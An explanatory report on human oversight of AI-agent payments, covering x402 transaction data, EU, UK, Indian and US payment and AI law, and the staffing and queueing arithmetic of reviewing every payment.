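# Can people oversee high-speed, high-volume payments made by AI agents?

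## What agentic payments are and what overseeing them could mean

An agentic payment is one in which an AI agent decides at least part of the timing, amount, payee or purpose, under authority given by a person or firm. An AI agent is software that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human input. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The principal is the person or firm on whose behalf the agent pays. A mandate is the principal's recorded grant of authority, which sets what the agent may pay for, whom it may pay, how much it may spend and until when.

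Visa, the card network, divides agentic payments into two groups. An agent that books a flight or manages a subscription for someone makes ordinary consumer-sized payments, which cards handle well. A program that buys data or computing time from another program makes frequent payments, usually well under a dollar each, and a fixed card fee can exceed the price of the purchase.

Software has paid people's regular bills for decades. With a standing order, the customer fixes the payee, amount and date, and the bank's computer repeats the payment until the customer cancels it. With a Direct Debit, the British arrangement in which the payee collects the money, the amount can change. An energy company, for example, reads the meter, works out the bill, notifies the customer and collects the payment. A card subscription works similarly, with the merchant charging a stored card. In each case, the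 customer chooses the payee at the start, and a contract or bill determines the rest. By contrast, an AI agent told to keep a warehouse stocked chooses the supplier, the quantity and when to buy. It may also choose differently when the same situation recurs, because language models sample their output from probabilities. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, calls this a move from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay".

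The boundary between agentic payments and ordinary automated payments is blurred in places. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a post by Munday on the Bank of England's staff blog, relays four steps of adoption from Visa: an agent recommends products, then pays with the user's verification, then pays by rules fixed beforehand (such as renewing a service when usage reaches a threshold), and finally handles a payment from start to finish and deals with other agents. The rule-based step is close to a standing order with a condition attached. *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm Clifford Chance's notes of a meeting in June, gives a similar range of examples, from paying a train fare on boarding to finding the best price for something. The participants had no agreed definition of an agent. Oversight depends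 on how much the mandate leaves open, since a person who has already fixed the payee and the amount has little left to check.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a firm's agent needs a $2 credit report on a supplier and buys it over x402, a protocol that builds payment into an ordinary web request. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, an analysis from the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, describes the exchange between the machines. With the principal's part added, it runs like this:

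1. The firm puts money in a digital wallet and gives the agent a mandate. A person can set limits here, before any payment exists.
2. The agent concludes that it needs the report and picks a seller. A person could look over the plan or restrict the list of sellers.
3. The agent requests the report, and the seller's server answers with the web status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. A person could now approve or refuse this particular purchase.
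4. The agent signs an authorisation for $2 in a stablecoin, a digital token that tracks the value of a currency. Software holding the signing key could refuse to sign, or could wait for a person.
5. A facilitator, an intermediary service, checks the signature and submits the payment to the blockchain. It could in principle hold the payment for review.
6. The blockchain records the transfer. Soon afterwards the payment reaches settlement finality, the point after which the payment system cannot undo it.
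7. The seller delivers the report. A person can still inspect the purchase, complain or ask for a refund, but the money comes back only if the seller returns it or a court orders it to.

Hodge points out that, in practice, nobody reviews anything between the agent's signature and the facilitator's broadcast, which leaves no place for a confirmation step or a review queue. The whole exchange takes about a second, according to *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), a count by Bitquery, a company that indexes blockchain data. Card payments take longer. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, put card settlement at one to three business days, and cardholders can dispute a charge after that.

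### Too fast, or too many

People who say that nobody can oversee payments by AI agents may mean that the payments are too fast, so each is final before a person can react to it. Or they may mean that there are too many, so a person could check any one payment but not all of them.

Speed and volume can cause problems separately. A treasury agent that sends one $5 million transfer a day over an instant payment system raises only a problem of speed. Holding each transfer for an hour would solve it, since one employee could easily check one transfer a day. An agent that queues a million invoices for settlement tomorrow evening raises only a problem of volume. There is time to examine any one invoice but not all of them, and holding the batch for another hour would barely help.

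Machine purchases over x402 often combine both. Bitquery followed one wallet on Base, a blockchain that the crypto exchange Coinbase built, and found that it had made 13.2 million payments to the same seller over 52 days. That is about three payments a second, at roughly 0.7 cents each. No single payment is worth a person's attention. Hodge observes that such payments fall below nearly every value threshold and above nearly every count threshold, so value and count controls built around human spending both fail. A fault in this kind of stream does its damage through repetition, so the quantity to watch is the exposure window, which is the time between the first faulty payment and when a person or system stops the payments.

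### Two meanings of continuous human oversight

"Continuous human oversight" can mean two arrangements that place quite different demands on people. Under per-payment approval, or "human in the loop", a person must approve each payment before the agent makes it. Under live supervision, or "human on the loop", a person continuously watches the stream of payments and can stop it, but does not approve each one.

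Per-payment approval handles speed by making each payment wait, but it fails when there are too many payments to review. It also relies on the approver checking each payment. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking, can turn approval into a reflex. Live supervision doesn't require a decision on each payment, so volume does not overwhelm it in the same way. However, the supervisor must notice a problem and trigger a stop mechanism (a means of halting the agent or its payments, often called a kill switch) before losses in the exposure window grow large. Where settlement is final within seconds, the supervisor can prevent only payments that have not yet gone out.

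Several other controls don't need a person present at each moment. A pre-set limit is a rule fixed in advance, which software enforces by blocking or escalating payments that fall outside it. A velocity limit is a pre-set limit on the number or total value of payments in a period. In a sampling review, people check a selection of payments, usually afterwards. Automated monitoring is software that scores or tests every payment and raises alerts or blocks it. None of these is continuous human oversight in either sense. Whether they can still satisfy an oversight duty is a separate question. An oversight duty is a legal or supervisory requirement that people control, monitor or answer for an automated system. The question concerns both the firms that deploy agents and payment service providers, which are the banks and other regulated firms that carry out payments for customers.

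### How common agentic payments are

Four protocols come up in nearly every account of the field:

- AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol), from Google, lets a merchant or payment firm verify through signed mandates that a user authorised an agent's purchase.
- ACP (Agentic Commerce Protocol), from OpenAI and Stripe, connects AI assistants to merchants so that a user can buy within a conversation.
- MPP (Machine Payments Protocol), from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, handles payments between machines. Dune, a data firm that sells through it, describes "sessions" in which an agent authorises a spending limit once and then streams tiny payments under it.
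- x402, which Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare started and the Linux Foundation now looks after, puts a stablecoin payment inside a web request.

Davidovic and Tourpe find that people typically remain involved in reviewing and finalising consumer purchases, even where an agent has searched for and compared products. This was true of the best-known trial, Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, which Stripe announced with Etsy's American sellers on board and more than a million Shopify merchants to follow. Buyers confirmed their shipping details and paid inside the chat, as Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) explains. By early March 2026 only around a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through any AI tool, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*, which also relays a report that users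 researched products in the chatbot but did not buy them there. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates the feature's removal to 4 March; OpenAI turned to apps for ChatGPT instead. The failure is evidence of weak demand for shopping in a chat window, but poor evidence about unsupervised spending, because each buyer approved each payment.

Machine payments look far more numerous. The Clifford Chance notes cite a reported total of more than 150 million x402 transactions. They add that volumes have since fallen substantially and that incentives may have produced the early numbers. *AI Agents Were Supposed to Power a New Economy on Blockchain* (Hoang, 2026) had already reported a fall of more than 90 per cent by February. Several outsiders have checked the figures, which they can do because x402 settles on public blockchains.

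| Count by | Coverage | Payments | Value | After screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, with the data firm Artemis | x402, May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | Figures already exclude identified wash and test activity |
| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to about 3 August 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.64 million | No test for organic demand |
| Bitquery | Five blockchains, August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion, 88% of it through one bridge between blockchains | About 2.2 million agent payments |
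| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $25.6 million looks like commerce; 0.6–7.5% of that looks agentic |

In the most thorough check, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 settlements on Base over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. They could not use the usual signs of fake trading, such as machine-like timing or identical small sums, because real agents show them too. They instead checked whether the money ever reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets, grouping wallets mainly by who had first funded them. About 21 per cent of settlements were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64 per cent stayed inside a linked group. The remaining 15 per cent reached a party outside any group they could identify.

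Their data also help to explain the rise and fall. Three wallets made 27.1 million payments to themselves, nearly all in November 2025, and then stopped within two seconds of one another. Facilitators pay the network fees, so inflating the count costs little. Reproducing every settlement in the study would cost about $355,583 in fees. A company that holds wallets for many customers could leave the same trace as the 64 per cent while serving real demand, and Ling and colleagues do not call that traffic fake.

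The 15 per cent amounts to some 73,000 payments a day. Bitquery's figure for August is about 71,000 a day, after excluding two repeating loops that made up 83 per cent of the agent payments it found. The match is partly luck, because the periods, networks and methods differ. Bitquery's figure also leaves out Solana, where it could not identify the payments reliably. Still, both figures suggest tens of thousands of payments a day on the chains analysed, while the headline totals suggest hundreds of thousands. Hodge's range for the agentic share is rougher. His tests treat a payer that always pays the same price as a script, which may wrongly exclude an agent with a single job.

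Newer figures need the same caution. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain-security company, cited 75 million x402 transactions in a recent 30-day period, more than a third of the total Hodge counted in sixteen months. *x402-Zahlungen* (Adrian, 2026) reports that on 3 October 2026 a dashboard showed a seven-day average of 525,618 x402 payments a day on another blockchain, the XRP Ledger. The dashboard belongs to t54, and in the Base data less than 1 per cent of the settlements from the cluster around t54 reached an outside party. Payments that agents make by card or inside companies' own systems leave no public record, so nobody outside the firms involved can count them.

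### A prospective problem

There is a fair case that the oversight problem lies mostly in the future, because the sums are tiny, consumers still confirm their purchases, and participants at the June roundtable saw no clearly scalable use yet. But some of the same participants said that developers have to build guardrails into the system in advance because it is changing so quickly. Davidovic and Tourpe likewise warn that developments which once took years can now arrive within months. The argument for acting early seems stronger in one respect, because x402 already runs without a place for human review, and adding one later would mean changing how wallets and facilitators work. There is also some sign that people now set up wallets specifically for x402 payments. wallstreet:online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* reports that the blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis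 found that the median gap between a wallet's first funding and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The public record does not yet include a case that combines a high volume of agent payments with serious money. As an illustration, a hypothetical firm's agents might make 1,000,000 payments a day averaging $2, or $2 million in all. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is about 11.6 payments and $23 every second. Four wallets as busy as the one Bitquery followed would make as many payments. The firm's daily spending would be about 94 times what Jin and colleagues measured for all x402 traffic on Base.

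## What the law requires of human oversight

A law on automated payments can require that a person approve every payment, that a person be able to step in, or only that someone answer for the result. Most of the binding rules that apply to agentic payments don't require a person to approve each one. European and British payment law comes closest, because by default the payer has to authenticate each electronic payment, but the exemptions are broad. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires people to confirm every decision in only one case, which is unrelated to payments.

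### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act's main oversight rules apply only to systems it classes as "high-risk". The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it, such as a firm that licenses a purchasing agent from a software company. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the article's wording as of 27 July 2026, after this year's amendments.

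Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Overpaying suppliers is usually a commercial problem for a firm rather than a risk of this kind, but an agent that empties a family's account might pose such a risk. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

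Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation well enough to detect and deal with anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
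- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These are all abilities, and the paragraph doesn't oblige anyone to use them on each output. On a stricter reading, the overseer must be able to override the system in any particular situation, and someone who sees only a daily total arguably can't do that for payment number 600,000. The reference to reversing an output is also hard to apply, because a settled x402 payment is final. But reversal is only one of several alternatives in the text, and a person who can block a seller or switch off the agent has some of the others.

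Paragraph 5 is the best evidence against the strict reading, because it is the only place in Article 14 where the legislators explicitly required a human check on every decision. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, except in police, migration, border and asylum uses where the law considers this check disproportionate.

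It is less clear whether Article 14 requires live supervision. People must be able to monitor the system and interrupt it during use, which seems to conflict with letting an agent make payments all weekend while nobody is on call. But the article sets no ratio of overseers to payments and no maximum reaction time. Oversight measures must match the system's autonomy, so an agent that chooses its own payees and amounts needs more oversight than one that renews a subscription. A court could conclude that some agents need a person watching throughout. No court has decided this, because the article does not apply yet.

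The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who watches a dashboard but may not halt the agent would probably lack the necessary authority. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk of the kind the Act covers, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Otherwise, they may organise their own staff and resources as they choose.

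Banks and other regulated financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with the internal-governance rules that financial law already imposes on them. They must still meet the duty to assign competent people. An ordinary company whose agents buy supplies can't satisfy the monitoring duty this way.

### Whether a payment agent is high-risk

Most payment agents probably fall outside these articles. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), a system can be high-risk because it is a product under EU product-safety law, or a safety component of one, or because it falls under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. Making payments is not among the eight areas in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which range from biometrics to the administration of justice.

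The nearest entry is point 5(b), which covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. The concern, according to a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is that such systems determine people's access to money, housing, electricity and telecommunications, and may discriminate. Slides on the Bank of Finland's website list credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as the only two high-risk uses in finance.

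Point 5 covers only the particular uses listed under its heading, and an agent that settles invoices performs none of them. This is true even though the heading refers to "essential private services" and the Commission's draft guidelines count payment services among these, as DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reports.

An agent can still be classed as high-risk because of its other tasks. If the agent that bought the $2 credit report used it to decide whether a self-employed plumber may pay later, it would seem to be evaluating a natural person's creditworthiness. The same decision about a limited company would fall outside point 5(b), which covers only natural persons. The Act exempts listed systems from the high-risk class if they do no more than a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but DLA Piper notes that this exemption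 is never available to a system that profiles people.

A provider's marketing can also make a system high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material suggests otherwise. A general-purpose office agent that handles both recruitment and purchasing might therefore need Article 14's features even for a customer who uses it only to pay bills. It's uncertain how widely this will apply, because the guidelines are still a draft, the consultation closed only in July, and even the final version will not bind the EU's Court of Justice.

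Annex III also lists safety components of critical digital infrastructure. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, makes it harder to argue that the agent is one. Its recitals confine safety functions to preventing or mitigating risks to the health and safety of persons or property. They exclude systems that serve only efficiency, automation or convenience, as most purchasing agents do.

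Point 5(b) expressly excludes software that monitors payments for fraud. DLA Piper says the Commission applies this exception only when fraud detection is the main purpose, and does not extend it to checks against money laundering. Those checks usually fall outside point 5(b) anyway, because they rarely assess anyone's creditworthiness. People who use AI for purely personal purposes still have no deployer duties under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

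The high-risk duties have also been delayed. For Annex III systems, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to a table by the law firm Arthur Cox. They now start on 2 December 2027, and those for systems in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The Omnibus attributes much of the difficulty to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities. Articles 14 and 26 therefore impose no duties today on a firm whose agents only buy things for the firm, and may still impose none in 2028. They remain the most detailed statement of human oversight in binding law, and firms outside the high-risk class may still use them as a model.

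### Decisions about individuals under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, already applies, whether or not a system is on the high-risk list. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

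The test is what the decision does to an individual. When a firm's agent buys a data feed from a company, it decides nothing about any individual. But refusing an insurance payout, withholding a freelancer's fee or freezing a customer's account can deprive a person of money they need or are owed. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice extended the article to a credit agency's score when the lender relies heavily on it. An agent that only recommends non-payment may therefore be making the decision in the eyes of the law.

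It is harder to say whether Article 22 applies to consumer purchases. If an agent buys a flight, its user owes the fare, which is a kind of legal effect. But the user asked for the purchase, so the exceptions for contracts and explicit consent would normally cover it. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) treats the question as open wherever no person meaningfully reviews the transaction. The firm notes that people in the UK generally have a right to know that a decision is automated and to request human review. The UK loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept those safeguards.

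In practice, the GDPR obliges a firm to have someone available to reconsider a decision when the affected person asks. A firm could instead involve a person in every decision, so that none is "solely" automated. But under guidelines that European data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018, that person's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and they must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. Someone who approves thousands of payments a day by reflex would not count. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations planning oversight under the AI Act take cues from the GDPR. The requirement that the person have real influence over the decision seems the most useful part to borrow.

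### Consent and authentication in EU and UK payment law

Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), the EU's current payment law, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 follow the same model. The payer can consent to a single payment or a series, in whatever form they have agreed with their payment service provider. A well-drafted mandate can therefore count as consent to payments that the payer never sees individually.

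Authentication is the harder part. Strong customer authentication requires the provider to verify the payer with at least two independent elements drawn from knowledge (a PIN), possession (a phone) and inherence (a fingerprint). Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* adds that the payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee. For remote payments, the EU's technical standards require an authentication code that is valid only for that amount and payee, a rule payment lawyers call dynamic linking.

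An agent has no fingerprint to scan, and Freshfields observes that none of the current rules explicitly provides for authentication by anything other than a human. On a plain reading, the rules require a person to confirm each payment. But this confirmation is meant to prove who is paying, so a payer can pass the check and still buy something foolish.

Both articles describe ways around the difficulty. A person can authenticate once, when setting up the agent, and the provider can then issue a token, a substitute credential that carries proof of that authentication and works only for a limited time and scope. The weak point is the linking, because the later amounts and payees are unknown at setup and no code can be specific to them. Solicitors Journal concludes that such models must meet the authentication requirements in substance as well as form, but leaves open whether they do. A batch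 rule in the technical standards helps somewhat, since it lets one authentication cover many remote payments if the code is specific to the total amount and the named payees. That would suit an agent that queues invoices for the evening, but not one that finds sellers as it goes.

A provider may also skip authentication where an exemption applies. These are the ones that matter most for agents, with the amounts in the EU technical standards (Delegated Regulation 2018/389):

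| Type of payment | Condition for skipping authentication | Use to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low-value remote payment | Up to €30, and since the last authentication either no more than €100 in total or no more than five payments | Small, occasional purchases |
| Trusted payee | The payer has put the payee on a list held by the provider, and authenticated when doing so | Repeat purchases from known sellers, whatever the amount |
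| Recurring payment | Same amount to the same payee, with authentication when the series starts | Fixed subscriptions only |
| Low-risk remote payment | Up to €100, €250 or €500 for cards, if the provider's fraud rate is no higher than 0.13%, 0.06% or 0.01% respectively, and real-time analysis finds nothing suspicious | Ordinary shopping, at the provider's discretion |
| Corporate payment process | A dedicated process closed to consumers, which the regulator accepts as equally secure | Company agents, if a bank offers such a process |

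The low-value exemption suits small machine payments, but a high-volume payer would reach its limits quickly. If the hypothetical firm made its million $2 payments a day from one account, and a dollar equaled a euro, the €100 ceiling would require a new authentication after about every 50 payments, or roughly 20,000 authentications a day. Under the five-payment alternative, the firm would need nearly 170,000. The corporate exemption is the realistic option for such a firm, and it depends on the security of the whole process rather than on checks of individual payments.

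Payments that the merchant starts are outside the rule, because strong authentication applies when the payer initiates a payment electronically. The payer normally authenticates when setting up the merchant's mandate remotely, and the merchant then charges as agreed. For these payments, PSD2 gives the payer eight weeks to reclaim a charge if the authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the charge exceeded what the payer could reasonably have expected. If the payer's own agent places the order and triggers the charge, the payer's side has arguably initiated the payment, so it may not count as merchant-initiated. The UK kept the same framework when it left the EU, with amounts in pounds.

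A replacement for PSD2 is close to adoption. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on the Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026 and the text then went to the European Parliament. Dnews' *Μετρητά χωρίς ΑΤΜ και επιστροφή χρημάτων στα θύματα τραπεζικής απάτης* (2026) reports that the final vote is expected to start on 14 December and that the responsible committee's rapporteurs recommend no changes. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) says most rules will apply 21 months after entry into force, and verification of the payee's name after 27, whereas Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* gives 18 to 21 months from publication. In April, Clifford Chance estimated a start in the first half of 2028, assuming formal adoption in the spring, but 21 months from a December vote would run to the second half of that year. The measures in Legal 500's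 summary cover checks on payees' names, refunds for people tricked by fraudsters posing as their bank, and the liability of online platforms, and none of them sets a rule for AI agents.

### India's recurring mandates

India's rules for recurring payments specify what the customer does at each stage, while European law largely leaves this to providers. Under the Reserve Bank of India's e-mandate framework, a customer registers a mandate with an extra authentication step and sets either a fixed amount or a maximum. At least 24 hours before each charge, the card issuer or other provider notifies the customer of the merchant's name, the amount and the date. The customer can then opt out of that charge or cancel the mandate.

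In June 2022, India's central bank set a ceiling of ₹15,000 (roughly $160) on later charges made without a fresh authentication. In December 2023, it raised the ceiling to ₹100,000 for mutual-fund subscriptions, insurance premiums and credit-card bills. The customer must authenticate each charge above the ceiling. Firms should check these amounts before relying on them, because Indian payment rules are still changing. Legal 500's *Global Payment Matters* (2026) lists new Digital Payment Security Controls Directions among the quarter's developments.

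The framework combines per-payment approval for large charges with a chance to object to small ones, and it works because a household has a handful of subscriptions. It suits agents badly because a purchase that takes a second cannot wait for a day's notice, and the hypothetical firm would receive a million notices a day. The advance registration and the maximum amount suit agents much better.

### When an agent's payment is authorised in the United States

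American payment law is mostly concerned with who bears the loss. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* divides the rules by type of payment:

- Regulation E governs electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. If a consumer gives an agent the credentials to pay, the law presumes that the transfers are authorised, even when the agent does something the consumer did not intend.
- Regulation Z governs consumer credit cards. A payment is authorised if whoever initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority. The cardholder can still dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss.
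- Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, governs commercial payment orders and wire transfers. If the bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the customer, even if it was in fact unauthorised.

Goodwin considers it largely settled that the customer, not the bank, is responsible for what follows when the customer hands over credentials, unless the bank broke its own security procedure or knew that the customer had withdrawn permission. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues at Fenwick disagree. In *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, they call it unresolved whether giving an AI agent access to an account satisfies Regulation E. They quote the regulation's definition of an unauthorised transfer, which depends on whether someone other than the consumer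 had "actual authority". They add that the regulation does not settle what happens when an agent violates its instructions.

Goodwin's argument seems stronger in the simple case, where a consumer gives an agent a card number or a bank login. Under Regulation E, a consumer who gives someone else a card has long been responsible for that person's transfers until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized, and a court could easily extend this rule to software. The argument is less clear for a token that limits the agent to one merchant or $50, because the consumer never gave the agent general access. A transfer that exceeded those limits would look much more like one made without actual authority. Klungness and colleagues also point out that Regulation E's protections have not been extended to payments made purely in crypto, so a consumer whose agent pays over x402 may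 be unable to use the regulation to dispute a transfer as unauthorized.

The harder disputes are between users and the companies that supply agents. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within every limit the user set, but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The bank has done nothing wrong. Whether the agent stayed within its authority depends on what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and what records exist. This is decided case by case under common-law principles.

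British law is unsettled on the same point. Solicitors Journal finds no specific guidance on liability where an agent orders too much, pays the wrong merchant or misreads its instructions. Freshfields suggests that regulators might borrow from the UK's rules for people tricked into paying fraudsters. Under those rules, the sending provider reimburses the consumer in most cases, up to £85,000 per claim, and the receiving provider contributes half. Because agents can make many payments quickly, total reimbursements could be large.

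### Authorisation and oversight are different duties

Authorisation decides whether a payment binds the payer, and so who bears the loss. An oversight duty concerns whether anyone controls the system that makes the payments. Suppose one of the hypothetical firm's agents gets stuck in a loop and buys the same $2 report 40,000 times in an hour, using valid credentials and staying within the day's limit. If the payments are bank orders under Article 4A and the bank followed the agreed procedure, every payment binds the firm even though it had no working oversight, and the firm loses $80,000. Now suppose a thief steals the agent's credentials and an alert employee stops the payments within a minute. The oversight worked well, but there is still a dispute over who bears the loss from the payments that got through.

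Authorisation and oversight are separate duties, and a firm can meet them with different parts of one design. Signed mandates help to show authorisation. Google's AP2 records the user's advance instructions and the final approval of a purchase, although Klungness and colleagues caution that no court or regulator has yet tested that kind of evidence. A stop mechanism and a person with the power to use it help to meet the oversight duty. Logs help with both duties, because they help to prove what the user allowed and let an overseer find out what the agent did. In British financial firms, named senior managers are also accountable for their areas of the business, however good the paperwork is.

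In the United States, the power to intervene in payments can also expose a company to licensing requirements. Whether a company needs a state money transmitter licence depends on whether it receives money for transmission or exercises meaningful control over other people's funds. Klungness and colleagues explain that a tool that only carries out payments its users have already authorised is more likely to count as plain software. A platform that can pause, redirect or override payments may attract closer scrutiny and need licences, even if it built those powers to prevent fraud. A company that supplies agents to the public therefore has a reason to leave out the controls that an oversight duty would require, or to give them to the customer or an already licensed bank.

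## The arithmetic of checking every payment

A firm can require a person to approve every payment its agents make, even where the law doesn't. Whether that makes sense depends mainly on how many reviewers the firm needs and how the cost of their time compares with the cost of the errors they prevent.

### Staffing

The number of reviewers a firm needs on a given day is:

*reviewers = payments × seconds per review ÷ productive seconds per reviewer*

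Suppose the hypothetical firm with 1,000,000 payments a day spends 30 seconds reviewing each one, enough to read the payee, the amount and the agent's stated reason. A reviewer with six productive hours has 21,600 seconds a day, so the firm needs about 1,390 reviewers. Agents also pay at weekends, so if reviewers work five days in seven, the firm must employ about 1,940 people, before allowing for holidays and illness. Five-second reviews would reduce the number needed each day to about 230, and two-minute reviews would raise it to about 5,560.

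*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, generalizes this constraint: the number of outputs multiplied by the review time for each must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Training, tools and hiring can raise review capacity, but more slowly than AI can raise output. In an afternoon, the firm could double the number of payments its agents make, but hiring another 1,390 reviewers would take longer.

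Software can reduce the work by referring only unusual payments to people. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that tests each payment against the owner's rules and refers exceptions to a person. The target is to block or refer at most 5 per cent of legitimate payments, a hypothesis not yet tested. If the firm's software referred 5 per cent of all payments, the firm would need about 70 people to review 50,000 payments a day. That is feasible for a large company, but people would no longer be approving every payment.

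### Why queues lengthen

These figures assume that reviewers are never idle. In practice payments arrive irregularly, and a reviewer can't use an idle minute later, when three payments arrive at once. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a standard queueing formula in which the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. For a lone reviewer whose checks average 30 seconds, with a typical amount of variation, the average wait is two minutes when the reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time, four and a half minutes at 90 per cent and about 50 minutes at 99 per cent.

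Teams cope better, because whoever is free takes the next payment. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on agents as they run, gives the formula for a team. Here it is applied to the 50,000 referred payments, assuming that they arrive at random around the clock:

| Reviewers on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87% | 5 seconds |
| 19 | 91% | 11 seconds |
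| 18 | 96% | 39 seconds |
| 17 | Work exceeds capacity | Grows without limit |

So three absences can turn a five-second wait into a queue that never clears. Surges can also cause long queues. To review every payment, the firm would need an average of 347 people working at any moment. With 350 on duty, a 10 per cent surge lasting one hour would leave about 3,800 payments waiting, and the team would need another eleven and a half hours to clear them. A fault that makes an agent pay faster would also create a surge, which would delay the review of that agent's payments.

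Reviewers can shorten a queue by spending less time on each item. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model this is the rational response, because each minute spent on one item delays everything behind it. Their result is theoretical, but *Flow-by-Flow* cites consistent evidence from patent offices. When a promotion gives an examiner fewer hours for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

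### When a review pays for itself

At $30 an hour, a 30-second review costs $0.25. It prevents a loss only if the payment is wrong and the reviewer notices. If *c* is the cost of the review, *p* the chance that the payment is wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer notices a wrong payment, and *v* the payment's value, the review saves *p × d × v* on average. Setting the saving equal to the cost gives the break-even value:

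*v\* = c ÷ (p × d)*

If 1 per cent of payments are wrong and reviewers notice 70 per cent of those, *v\** is $0.25 ÷ 0.007, or about $36. Both percentages are assumptions, and the share that reviewers notice, *d*, varies widely between tasks. Under these assumptions, the firm would spend $250,000 a day to stop 7,000 wrong payments worth $14,000, or about $18 for every dollar saved.

| Change to one input | Break-even value |
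|---|---|
| None | $36 |
| Reviewers cost $10 an hour | $12 |
| 10% of payments are wrong | $3.60 |
| 0.1% of payments are wrong | $357 |
| Reviewers notice every error | $25 |
| Reviewers notice 35% of errors | $71 |
| Reviews take 5 seconds and still catch 70% | $6 |

No single change in the table brings the break-even value down to the firm's $2 average. That would take either a review lasting 1.7 seconds or an error rate of about 18 per cent, which is high enough that the firm should switch the agents off.

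The last row is also too optimistic, because reviewers miss more errors when they hurry. Bartolucci and Vivo assume a curve on which each extra second of checking finds fewer additional errors than the one before. If a 30-second review catches 70 per cent of errors on that curve, and unlimited time would catch them all, a 5-second review catches only about 18 per cent. The break-even value is then $23, and shortening the review further can't bring it below about $21. A different curve would give different figures, but some loss of accuracy seems unavoidable.

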